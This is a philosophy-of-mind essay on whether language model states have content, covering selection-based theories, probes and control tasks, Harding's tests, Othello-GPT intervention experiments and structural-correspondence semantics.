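Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training involves real selection but questions what it selects for. A frog whose visual system misfires goes hungry, so the animal that has the states also suffers the consequences. Training a language model selects for adequate language. Raters do apply worldly norms such as factuality, but the model receives only a score for a piece of text. In Cojocariu's view, the raters are in contact with the world, and the model is connected to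 it only through them. Selection-based theories worked for frogs and bees because these animals were in direct contact with the things their states were about when selection acted on them. Theorists did not need to state this condition before language models, which do not meet it.

Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. For the settlers, "outside" comes to mean a lethal vacuum, and the meaning of "heavy" shifts with the weaker gravity. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. Cojocariu takes this to show that its states follow text about a world rather than the world itself. Today's models would probably avoid this mistake if the prompt mentioned Mars, since people have written a lot about its atmosphere. More importantly, frogs also keep snapping when an experimenter replaces their flies with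 pellets. On Millikan's and Shea's theories, such a frog misrepresents the pellets, so its state must have content. Recommending fresh air on Mars looks like the same kind of mistake.

The point about who suffers the consequences is harder to answer. The frog's state exists because it benefited the frog's ancestors, but no network benefits from its own accuracy. However, if the sniffer dog misses a bomb during a search, people may die, and its rewards in training depended on where the trainer believed the explosives were. It would still be odd to deny that the dog's states are about explosives. Because the dog smells the explosives itself, the example better supports the claim that a state can have content when the stakes are someone else's than the claim that it can have content when its contact with the world comes through someone else. When a model trains by running its own programs, the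 result of each run affects its weights without a rater's judgement in between. This part of its connection to the world therefore does not come through someone else, though it extends only to what programs do.

Cojocariu's objection also takes grounding to be what needs explaining. For Cojocariu, organisms achieve grounding through experience, and a cat tracking a mouse has it without representing anything. Someone who accepts this will not think any training history is enough for grounding. But someone who wants to know whether a state has content can reject Cojocariu's view of grounding and still take the question about selection seriously.

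### Controllers and the first representation

The selection requirement may also be too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak compares language models with PID controllers, the simple devices that keep an oven at a set temperature. Engineers tune these controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour, and in both cases people judge the success. Kryszak asks how language models differ.

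On the standard account, a language model may not differ in kind from an oven controller that keeps a running total of past temperature errors. When the oven is steady, this total settles at the value that compensates for the heat being lost, so it carries information about heat loss, and the controller uses it. Shea attributes representations to a charger-finding machine that is hardly more complicated. Anyone who finds it absurd that an oven represents heat loss has a reason to require more than the standard account does, but would have to specify a further requirement that the frog still meets. The comparison shows that even simple systems can have content in this sense, but it does not show that language models lack it.

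Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, asks how a physical system first comes to have representations, and argues that the main theories presuppose what they would have to explain. Selection-based theories apply to states that the rest of the system already uses to guide its behaviour. Wu grants that natural selection does not presuppose representation, but argues that this organised use does. Wu presents this as a gap in the theories, not an objection to their claims about systems that already have representations.

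The mushroom network suggests how the gap might be closed in simple cases. At the start, w₁ is 0, so x₁ has no effect on the output. After one training step, x₁ affects the output because it carries information about s. The network's use of x₁ and the reason for that use appear together, and describing them takes only multiplication and addition.

Wu would probably reply that x₁ is only a "statistical encoding", a state that captures regularities in data. Wu is interested in a more demanding kind of representation, which requires that the system's operations be sensitive to what a state is about, and that the system's own organisation, not just an observer, treat a mismatch as a failure. In the mushroom network, only the training procedure registers mismatches, so nothing registers them after training ends. But the frog may not meet this second requirement either, since it can swallow a pellet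 without registering any mistake. Wu's problem therefore matters more for explaining how reasoning begins than for deciding whether a network's states have any content at all.

### Copies and coincidences

Everyone who uses Llama-2 runs a copy of it, and a copy has usually had no training of its own. But a copy differs from Swampman because its match to the original is no accident. It has its weights because training produced them in the original model, much as a frog has its eyes because of what its ancestors' eyes did.

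Copying may supply the reproduction that the traditional theory of functions requires. Developers train several versions of a model, test them, and release copies of those that do well. Whole models compete for the same users and go through something like natural selection. But developers choose from a few versions by overall performance, so their choice can better explain why a model has so many copies than why it has a particular direction in its activation space.

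A closer analogue of Swampman is a network that gets its weights by chance. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an untrained language model whose random starting weights happen to be identical to those of a trained one. Like Shea on simple systems that come together by chance, they hold that its states have no content at first, and that even a little fine-tuning would begin to change this. In the mushroom network, a network that starts with w₁ at 0.1 and w₂ at 0 is identical to one that started with both at 0 and trained for one average step. Another such step raises w₁ to 0.19 in both networks, so both then have a link that training has strengthened.

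They also consider a model that acquires the same weights as a fine-tuned model through pre-training alone. This model would have only the contents that pre-training can supply, even though no test of the two finished models could distinguish them.

An untrained network with random weights still passes on information about its input, so a probe may find some property in its activations even though the network has learned nothing. If engineers freeze the random layers and train only a final layer on top, that layer will come to rely on whichever random units carry useful information. Training has then shaped the mechanism that uses those units, though not how the units respond. That could be enough for content, since the standard account's third condition also covers the mechanisms that use a state.

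It is awkward for a theory to imply that two identical networks can differ in content. In *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, Williams argues that researchers who look for representations in networks mainly want to predict failures and improve performance on the tasks people now use the networks for, and that training history matters little to these aims. A network that duplicated a trained one by chance would acquire deployment functions as soon as people used it.

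The drawback is that content varies with the user. Suppose a historian uses a model to find out what people have believed about the Great Wall, and an astronomy student uses the same model to find out what is visible from the Moon. If both get the answer "visible", the state that produced it could be correct for the historian and wrong for the student.

On a historical theory, both of them have the same content, but that content is harder to discover. Anyone can download Llama-2's weights, but Meta did not release its training text, so outsiders lack part of the evidence about what the model's states have the function of representing.

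## Testing a network for information, use and misrepresentation

Researchers outside Meta cannot see Llama-2's training text, but they can experiment on the model. Most evidence about what a network represents comes from such experiments on trained networks. In some, researchers measure what an internal state correlates with. In others, they change the state and record the effect on the output.

### Probes and control tasks

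Consider a model that fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children ___ at us". The right answer is "waves", not "wave", because the subject, "man", is singular. To find out whether a layer carries the subject's number, a researcher labels the subjects of thousands of sentences as singular or plural, runs the sentences through the model and saves the layer's activation vectors. The researcher then trains a probe to predict the label from the vector, keeping the model's weights fixed, and scores the probe on new sentences.

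The score puts a lower limit on the information in the vectors. If Z is the label and h the vector, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the vector. On average, a probe's loss cannot be lower than H(Z | h). If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about number. Failure shows much less, because a better probe might succeed.

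A probe's success can also mislead, because a vector often preserves nearly everything about the input, and a powerful probe could work out the subject's number by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check for this. Their main task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, so that every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

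On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of 4.5. Its 0.1-point gain on the real task may therefore reflect a greater capacity to memorize rather than anything about ELMo.

A control task has to target the particular shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning could be successfully patched, or inserted, into another computation. Patches from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still scored higher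 than this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes entirely from the probe. Its method scored 74 percent on random labels, which made it look unselective, although other tests suggested it was selective. If the probe alone were responsible, it should be able to learn the random labels from any vectors. Vectors that make individual words easy to identify may make the labels easier to memorise.

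A more serious limitation is that control tasks can detect a probe that memorises labels but not one that computes the property itself. A probe that had learned to find the subject of a sentence and check its ending would fail on random labels, so its selectivity would be high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in taking high selectivity to show that a vector encodes the property. High selectivity shows that the probe found a general pattern, but not whether the network or the probe computed the property.

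### Harding's three tests

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turns the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation into tests of whether a system's vectors represent a property Z, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. The system performs a task, and its outputs are scored by some measure. The layers up to a certain point produce a vector h for each input, and the later layers, called the downstream system, turn h into an output.

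The information test requires a successful probe, one whose loss on new inputs is below some threshold. Harding argues that such a probe also shows the information is exploitable in Shea's sense, because the pattern holds for new cases.

The use test removes the information and checks whether performance suffers. Nobody knows exactly how the downstream system extracts number from h, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for the ways it might. These should be successful and plausible, which may mean linear and no larger than necessary. Control tasks help here by ruling out probes that memorise, on the assumption that the downstream system does not memorise either. If g(h) stands for the probabilities that a probe assigns to the labels, an edit a must satisfy

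H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) for every plausible probe of number, and

D_KL(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0 for every plausible probe of any other property Y.

The first condition requires the edit to make the probes' predictions of number less certain. The second uses D_KL, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, to require that the edit leave other properties almost unchanged.

A two-dimensional example shows why the second condition matters. Let h be (1, 0.5). A probe for grammatical number reads the first entry, where 1 means a 99 percent probability that the subject is singular and 0 means 50 percent. A tense probe adds 0.6 times the first entry to 0.8 times the second, which gives 1. Setting the first entry to 0 raises the uncertainty about number from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, but it also lowers the tense reading to 0.4. If the model then produces the wrong verb, the lost tense information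 might be the cause. Changing h to (0, 1.25) instead removes the same number information and keeps the tense reading at 1.

Researchers often remove information by finding the direction a linear probe uses, deleting it from the vectors, and repeating this with new probes until no linear probe succeeds. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still succeed afterwards, and that deleting whole directions can disturb other properties, as in the example. Harding suggests searching for an edit while penalizing every change in the predictions of probes for other properties.

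Performance must also suffer in the expected way. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent, removing the information about grammatical number should move both toward 50 percent. If the model switched to "was" instead, its answer would be worse, but this wouldn't show that it had used number.

For misrepresentation, the edit changes which label the downstream system extracts. An edit moves the reading toward a chosen set of probabilities q if

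D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(a(h))) < D_KL(q ‖ g_Z(h))

for every plausible probe, again without disturbing other properties. When q is the truth, Harding calls the edit a correction. Suppose the model prefers "wave" for the man with the children, and the number probe is 90 percent sure that the subject is plural. The distance from the truth is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.3 bits. An edit that makes the probe 95 percent sure of "singular" reduces it to 0.07 bits. If the model now prefers "waves", then h misrepresented the subject's number.

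A simpler method would replace h with the vector from a similar sentence with a different subject. Harding objects that this method assumes the second vector represents its own sentence correctly, which is part of what the test should establish.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use Othello, a game in which players place black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from earlier ones. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. It never received a board or the rules.

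After the network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of four possible.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7 percent, compared with about 25 percent on the untrained network. The probe itself could still have been computing the board, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* raises.

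Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had error as low as 0.4 percent when the labels were "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, with 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product. The nonlinear probe may therefore have done some computing, but perhaps only this multiplication, not the much harder job of tracking which discs had changed colour.

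Garg supports this with a baseline that records who placed each disc and ignores later colour changes. The linear probe for "black" and "white" does worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks those changes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92 percent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the vectors at the latest move. They used gradient descent to change the vector, rather than the weights, until the probe classified a chosen square differently, for example as holding a black disc instead of a white one. They repeated the edit in later layers because those layers would otherwise have restored information about the real board. Then they compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test with a simpler edit, adding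 the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the vector.

| Change to one square | Average wrong predictions, no edit | Gradient edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The edits worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. The low error counts are also rough evidence that the edits left other squares alone, since disturbing those squares would often have changed the legal moves.

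Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer of OthelloGPT than the complete correct board. The usual interpretation, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves, which is too simple for this late stage of the game. Edits to the board still work at that stage, with 0.11 wrong predictions on average, so the network seems to use the board alongside some shortcut.

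*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that Othello-GPT has learned an accurate but imperfect model of the board. The experiments support this, and they meet the information and use criteria about as well as any available test. They also show that a represented board state can be false and still guide the output, but the experimenters made that state false themselves. Harding's correction test instead starts with the network's own mistakes. Experimenters change a state to match the facts and check whether the mistakes disappear.

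It is less certain what the state represents. A list of moves determines the board, so a state that correlates with a black disc on a square also correlates with a certain history of moves. The random games had no physical board, only a record of one in the program that generated them.

### Successors and larger models

*MetaOthello* (2026) studied networks trained on more than one variant of the game. Directions that a probe found for the classic game changed the network's representation of the board in another variant almost as well as that variant's own directions did, although the two sets were only moderately similar. This is probably because a large edit can work even if its direction is only partly correct. If the direction is off by 60 degrees, an edit twice as large moves the vector as far along the correct direction as the original edit would have if aimed correctly. A successful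 edit is therefore better evidence that some similar direction matters than that the probe's direction is exactly the vehicle.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned similar features of the board, and all reached up to 99 percent on a measure Yuan and Søgaard call unsupervised grounding. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one small network. However, similar features are only evidence that the models carry information about the board, and don't show whether they use it.

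Board games are convenient because the experimenter knows the true state and exactly what follows from it. In tests on ordinary language models, experimenters rarely know both. Beckmann and Queloz describe a sparse-autoencoder feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Its strongest responses occur only when the bridge is in the input. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge whatever the topic, even when asked about the most calorific food at McDonald's.

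This shows that the feature can affect the output, but Harding's use test requires that removing the feature damage performance on a task where the bridge matters. The patching experiments on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B also intervene on the network, but their probes predict whether a patch will succeed, which is a fact about the network and not about anything it might represent.

| Evidence | Information | Use | Possible misrepresentation |
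|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Nanda and colleagues | Yes | Yes | In part: edits create false boards |
| *MetaOthello* | Yes | Yes | In part, for the same reason |
| Yuan and Søgaard | Yes | Not from similar features alone | No |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | Yes | In part: amplifying it changes the output | No |
| Patched reasoning states | Only about whether patches succeed | The states affect the output, but no represented property is specified | No |

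### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) explain why researchers who agree about such results may still disagree about whether a network represents something. They distinguish three levels at which researchers use the word "represent". At the first, a state represents whatever it carries information about. At the second, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. At the third, the state must affect what the system does. Baker and colleagues do not rank the levels, since each suits different research.

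The nonlinear Othello probe belongs to the first level, the linear probe to the second, and the edits to the third. At the first level, the network's layers can add no information about the board, because the list of moves already determines it, but at the second level they make that information easier to use. The linear probe's accuracy rises from 91 percent in the first layer to 99.6 percent in the seventh.

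A state cannot misrepresent at the first level, which considers only the information it carries. Someone who puts on prism glasses may reach to the wrong side of a cup, although their visual system carries as much information about the cup as before. At the second level, a state can be wrong relative to a task. If the task is to find people, a state that responds to both faces and electrical outlets carries information about both but is wrong about outlets. At the third level, researchers look for the state that led to a particular mistake. Baker and colleagues add that a state can be correct while the rest of the system misuses it, as may happen with the prism glasses.

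Even the third level does not determine content. As Baker and colleagues note, researchers still debate what the frog's response to prey represents.

### Standards of evidence from neuroscience

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, divide the evidence more finely. They ask whether a response r is sensitive to a feature s, specific to it, invariant to other features n, and functional, meaning that the brain uses it downstream. The first three have formulas:

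sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s).

Sensitivity and specificity each run from 0 to 1. A whole activation vector that has 10 bits of entropy and carries the full 1 bit about grammatical number has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0.1. A single direction that carries the same bit and little else would be more specific, which is one reason to prefer it as the vehicle.

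Measuring invariance requires the right comparisons. Suppose that r tracks the number of the noun nearest the verb. In sentences such as "The man waves", that noun is the subject, so r looks perfectly sensitive to the subject's number. In a balanced set that includes sentences such as "The man with the children waves", the nearest noun's number doesn't predict the subject's, so r's sensitivity to the subject's number falls to 0, as does its invariance to the nearest noun. Pohl and colleagues make the same point with a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples but actually tracks their colour.

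Aizawa argues in *Evidence for Representation* that scientists can also support claims about representations by abductive reasoning, postulating unobserved states to explain behaviour. This matters less when researchers can observe every activation in a network, but it could help them decide what to look for.

### Is the state only a causal mediator?

In *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, John Krakauer and William Ramsey argue that what scientists usually present as evidence for neural representation is not evidence for it. They criticise an earlier version of the framework, from *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience* (2024). According to Sprevak and Fallon, they hold that we can explain and predict just as much by treating a neural state as a causal mediator, a link in a chain from stimulus to behaviour. They accept that there are representations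 at higher levels of cognition, but doubt that anyone has found them in neurons. This objection goes back to Ramsey's 2007 book. As Tonneau recounts in *Metaphor and Truth* (2011), the book distinguished genuine representation from mere reception and causal mediation.

The objection also applies to networks. A singular subject causes a certain state, and the state causes the model to output "waves". Anyone who knows these two facts can predict the effects of removing or changing the state, without saying that the state represents anything. Adding evidence of causation to evidence of correlation does not help, since any state that mediates between the subject and the output would show both. Brooke-Wilson (2019), in *Sources of Evidence for Neural Representation*, also concluded that the two together are not enough to establish representation.

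Some replies defend scientists' practice more than the claim itself. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, say that scientists should not abandon lines of research because of disputed philosophical arguments. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what representational notions enable scientists to do, rather than which property they pick out. Krakauer and Ramsey could accept that talk of representation is useful and still deny that it is true.

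A more direct reply is that mediators explain which output occurs but not why it succeeds. *Evaluating Neural Representations* (2024) argues that when we want to explain how perception and movement fit an animal to its surroundings, the most relevant cause of a sensory response is the object in the environment, not the steps in between. In Othello-GPT, we could predict every move from a complete list of causes and effects inside the network. But to explain why the moves are legal, we also have to mention that the network's states match the board, and to explain why an edited network makes illegal moves, we have to mention that its states no longer match. Shea attributes content to internal states because it helps explain such successes and failures.

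Krakauer and Ramsey might add the match with the board to their causal explanation. But an explanation that includes the match, its role in success and the training that produced it contains everything the standard account requires. The disagreement would then be about whether the standard account requires too little.

Sprevak and Fallon summarize the stricter demand as requiring evidence that depends on how higher-level computations "consume" a state. Othello-GPT comes fairly close to meeting it. Whether a move is legal depends on a whole line of squares, so the network has to combine the states of several squares, and changing one of them alters which moves it predicts elsewhere, in line with the rules. The demand has more force as an objection to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, where amplifying one feature makes the model talk more about one thing, since a trigger could have the same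 effect.

### What a correction shows

*Commentary on Favela and Machery* suggests that purely causal descriptions are of limited use in psychology and neuroscience, and that attention to purpose and misrepresentation could clarify when it is appropriate to talk of representation. Harding's third test is therefore especially important, because a mediator can lead to a bad result without misrepresenting anything. On Harding's definition, h misrepresents a property exactly when correcting h improves the output in an expected way. This definition can produce both false positives and false negatives.

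A state can be mistaken without making the output worse. In "The man with the children waved", the verb is the same for singular and plural subjects. If h represents the man as plural, correcting it would not improve the output, so Harding's definition does not count the state as misrepresenting. Harding acknowledges elsewhere that misrepresentation typically, but not always, makes performance worse, and the definition should allow for this. It could count a state as wrong if correcting it would improve the output on some related input, such as the same sentence in the present tense.

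A state can also pass the test without being mistaken. Suppose the subject is singular and the probe gives that label a probability of 70 percent, but a later layer gives too much weight to the word "children" and the model outputs "wave". Changing h to raise this probability to 99.9 percent reduces the distance from the truth from 0.51 bits to almost zero, and might outweigh the later layer's error. If the output improves, the definition counts h as misrepresenting the subject, although the error was in the later layer. Requiring h to favour the wrong label before the change would exclude this case.

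The case is harder if the state tracks only the number of the noun nearest the verb. Suppose that noun agrees in number with the subject in 90 percent of sentences. A probe for the subject's number will then be 90 percent accurate and may count as successful. For "the man with the children", the probe classifies the subject as plural, and correcting the state improves the network's choice of verb. We could say that the state misrepresents the subject's number, or that it correctly represents the nearest noun's number and the network relies on it too heavily. On the second description, the state leads to the wrong verb without misrepresenting anything.

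Harding's requirement to leave other properties unchanged prevents the test from choosing the first description by default. If the state carries only the nearest noun's number, no edit can change the reading for the subject without changing the reading for the nearest noun, so no edit qualifies as a correction. Harding says it may then be indeterminate which property the state represents. If the network tracks the two nouns separately, a researcher can correct the reading for the subject and leave the other unchanged, and an improvement is then much better evidence of an error about the subject.

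Even then, the error is relative to a task Harding stipulates. We can use the test to identify a mistake once we have reason to think the state's job is to carry the subject's number, but that reason has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's training. Harding accepts this limit and presents the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a theory that determines content.

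Othello-GPT would be a good subject for the correction test. The version that Li and colleagues trained on part of a set of about 140,000 championship games makes illegal predictions 5 percent of the time, so there are plenty of natural mistakes to study. A researcher could find the squares where the probe disagrees with the real board, correct the network's representation of them, and count how many illegal predictions become legal. If these corrections worked much better than random edits of the same size, errors in the network's internal board would explain many of its illegal moves. If they did not, the fault would probably lie in how later layers use the board, or in the shortcut that the network seems to use late in the game.

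## Content from structural correspondence

The experiments on Othello-GPT match one internal state to one square of the board. The claim that Llama-2 contains a map of the world is about many states at once, and means that the relations among them mirror the relations among places. Structural theories hold that this mirroring gives the states their content, or at least part of it. Anders Søgaard has used such theories to answer the octopus argument, as Williams recounts in the 2025 paper on structural correspondence. One thing can mirror another without direct contact, so the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts need not matter.

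### Three cities and three vectors

A structural correspondence is a mapping that preserves relations. Let f assign a thing in the world to each internal state, let R be a relation between states, and let R′ be a relation between things. The mapping preserves structure if, for any states x and y,

R(x, y) if and only if R′(f(x), f(y)).

Mallory calls this a homomorphism. It allows two states to stand for the same thing, while a stricter version, partial isomorphism, pairs each state with a different thing.

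Suppose a network's vectors are (1, 4) for Oslo, (3, 2) for Paris and (2, 0) for Madrid. Let R be "has a larger second entry than" and R′ be "is farther north than". The second entries run 4, 2, 0, and the cities run from north to south in the same order, so the mapping preserves the relation. The distances also correspond:

| Pair | Distance between vectors | Distance between cities |
|---|---|---|
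| Paris and Madrid | 2.2 | 1,050 km |
| Oslo and Paris | 2.8 | 1,340 km |
| Oslo and Madrid | 4.1 | 2,390 km |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.99. If we swap the vectors for Paris and Madrid, the correlation drops to about 0.

This correspondence is less impressive than it looks, because we can always find one if we may choose either the pairing or the relation. Three vectors can be paired with three cities in six ways, and if all the distances differ, exactly one pairing puts the distances between vectors in the same order as the distances between cities. If the pairing is fixed, we can define R to hold between two vectors whenever the first one's city is north of the second's. Williams traces this worry back at least to Max Newman's 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell.

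Allowing only natural relations, such as order along a direction, does not solve the problem in a large network. If ten cities are represented by vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, some direction will almost always order them by latitude, and another will order them alphabetically. If a probe also works on new places, the match is unlikely to be accidental, but the vectors could still correspond to another structure that resembles geography, such as which place names occur together in text.

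### Churchland's state spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed a theory of this kind for neural networks in the 1980s. In his state-space semantics, a state's content depends on its position in activation space, and states that are close together have similar contents. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) say the theory explains several psychological findings, such as that people largely agree about which things are similar and that they recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

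Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the theory gives us no way to compare two minds or two networks. Under the theory, concepts are similar if they have similar positions in the same space, so comparing two networks requires a way to tell whether they have the same space. Fodor and Lepore thought the spaces would need dimensions with the same meanings, but sameness of meaning was what the theory was supposed to explain. If the networks have different numbers of units, their spaces do not even have the same number of dimensions.

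Laakso and Cottrell replied that we can compare distances instead of positions. They gave two networks the same m inputs, calculated the distance between every pair of activation vectors within each network, and correlated the two lists of m(m − 1)/2 distances. The correlation does not depend on how many units each network has, and it stays the same if we shift, rotate or uniformly rescale either space.

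Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples (196,251 pairs) into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Three groups of networks received measurements of the light from each sample in different encodings, such as 12 decimal numbers or 96 binary digits. They compared these groups to species with different sense organs. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks in the same group that started from different random weights, and above 0.8 between groups.

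However, the three encodings were fairly similar to begin with. Two had a correlation of nearly 1, and the third had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. A fourth group of networks was a harder test, because its input was only each sample's number in a list arranged by colour, which was almost uncorrelated with the other encodings. These networks matched the others less well. In a second experiment, which used less training, networks that received numbers had a correlation of only about 0.3 with networks that received light measurements. By contrast, networks with three to ten middle units had an average correlation of 0.93 if they used the same encoding.

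Laakso and Cottrell showed that we can compare networks of different sizes, and that such networks can arrange their inputs in very similar ways. They gave weaker evidence that networks with very different inputs can also arrange them similarly. Townsend (2023) later extended the method to face-recognition networks and found that the relations between categories of faces can vary from one network to another.

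### Does the same geometry mean the same content?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Laakso and Cottrell had compared the wrong spaces. The dimensions of an activation space are units, whereas those of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness and weight. Fodor and Lepore argued that a match between activation spaces does not establish a match in meaning. Even a partial match between semantic spaces may not be enough. Suppose two people agree about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. It is doubtful that they have similar concepts of a rock.

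Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, partly answers the objection by arguing that it assumes each unit contributes a dimension of meaning. If clusters of activation vectors carry the content instead, networks with different numbers of units can have clusters with the same contents. Shea regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as sufficient for sameness of content, provided that the networks form clusters and have learned to give the same responses to the same samples. A high score is not necessary, because two networks could arrange the same contents differently.

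The proviso about training is needed because matching structure alone does not connect a network to its own subject. Suppose one network sorts grey patches by brightness and another sorts musical notes by pitch. If each places its inputs at equal intervals along a line, their distances match perfectly, but a state for dark grey does not represent a low note. By 1998 Churchland had included a connection to the subject, making content depend both on a state's position relative to other contentful states and on causal relations to stable features of the environment.

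Fodor and Lepore then asked why causal relations should not give every other state its content if they can give the dimensions theirs. One possible answer is that a structure can supply content for states that nothing has caused yet. If a network has a map of Europe, a new vector halfway between those for Paris and Madrid can represent a place between the two cities. A theory that explains each state's content by that state's past causes does not cover this case.

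The geometry can also change without changing the network's outputs. *Adaptive, degenerate, and yet comparable?* (Grant, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point with simple linear networks. In the three-city example, suppose we multiply the first entry of every vector by 10 and divide the weights that receive it by 10. The outputs stay the same, but the vectors become (10, 4) for Oslo, (30, 2) for Paris and (20, 0) for Madrid. Oslo is then almost twice as far from Paris as from Madrid, and the correlation with real distances falls from 0.99 to −0.26.

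Order along the second entry survives this change, so the network still has a structure that corresponds to latitude. Whether it has a map depends on which relations we look at. The sensible choice is the relations that affect later processing, which we cannot find just by measuring distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues similarly warn that measures of similarity between brains and networks can lead to wrong conclusions about how a system works.

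### Colours, places and dates

Researchers have found many correspondences of this kind in language models. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting a network's vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Here the relation between the vectors is an offset, a step with a particular length and direction.

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, looked for a correspondence between language models' vectors for colour words and the way colours look, which text does not contain. They gave words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive" to BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared the resulting vectors with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system in which distance roughly matches how different two colours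 look. Similar colours tended to have similar vectors, though the match was modest, if statistically significant. Abdou and colleagues thought a perfect match unlikely, since many things besides perception influence how people use colour words.

Two years later, Gurnee and Tegmark got much stronger results for places. They also found directions for time, along which the order of a model's states for events tends to match the order in which the events happened.

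Barenholtz's 2026 results with simple word vectors make it less clear what these correspondences show. A language model's states may correspond to geography only because they correspond to text with a similar structure.

### When a system exploits a correspondence

Williams argues that a correspondence gives states content only if the system exploits it. This requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation between the internal states, and that the system's success at a task depend on how well this relation matches the one in the world.

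Brains provide examples of both kinds of correspondence. A rat has place cells, each of which fires mainly when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If the models are right, the rat exploits the match between connections and locations.

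The touch area of a rat's brain also contains a kind of map, because its neurons lie in roughly the same order as the parts of the body they respond to. But Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that behaviour depends on how these neurons connect to each other, not on their layout. Hartmann and colleagues connected infrared sensors to this area, in an order that matched the map for some rats but not for others. Rats with the matching order learned to use the sensors faster, but both groups eventually did equally well.

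Facchin also doubts that an activation space can be a vehicle at all, because a group of neurons can be in only one state at a time. Its states for Oslo and Madrid therefore never exist together and cannot be parts of one internal map. This is more of a problem for the idea that Llama-2 contains something like a paper map than for the claim that it exploits relations between vectors. When a prompt mentions both cities, both vectors exist at once, and attention heads can compare them. If it mentions only Oslo, later layers may still respond to how far the vector lies along a direction.

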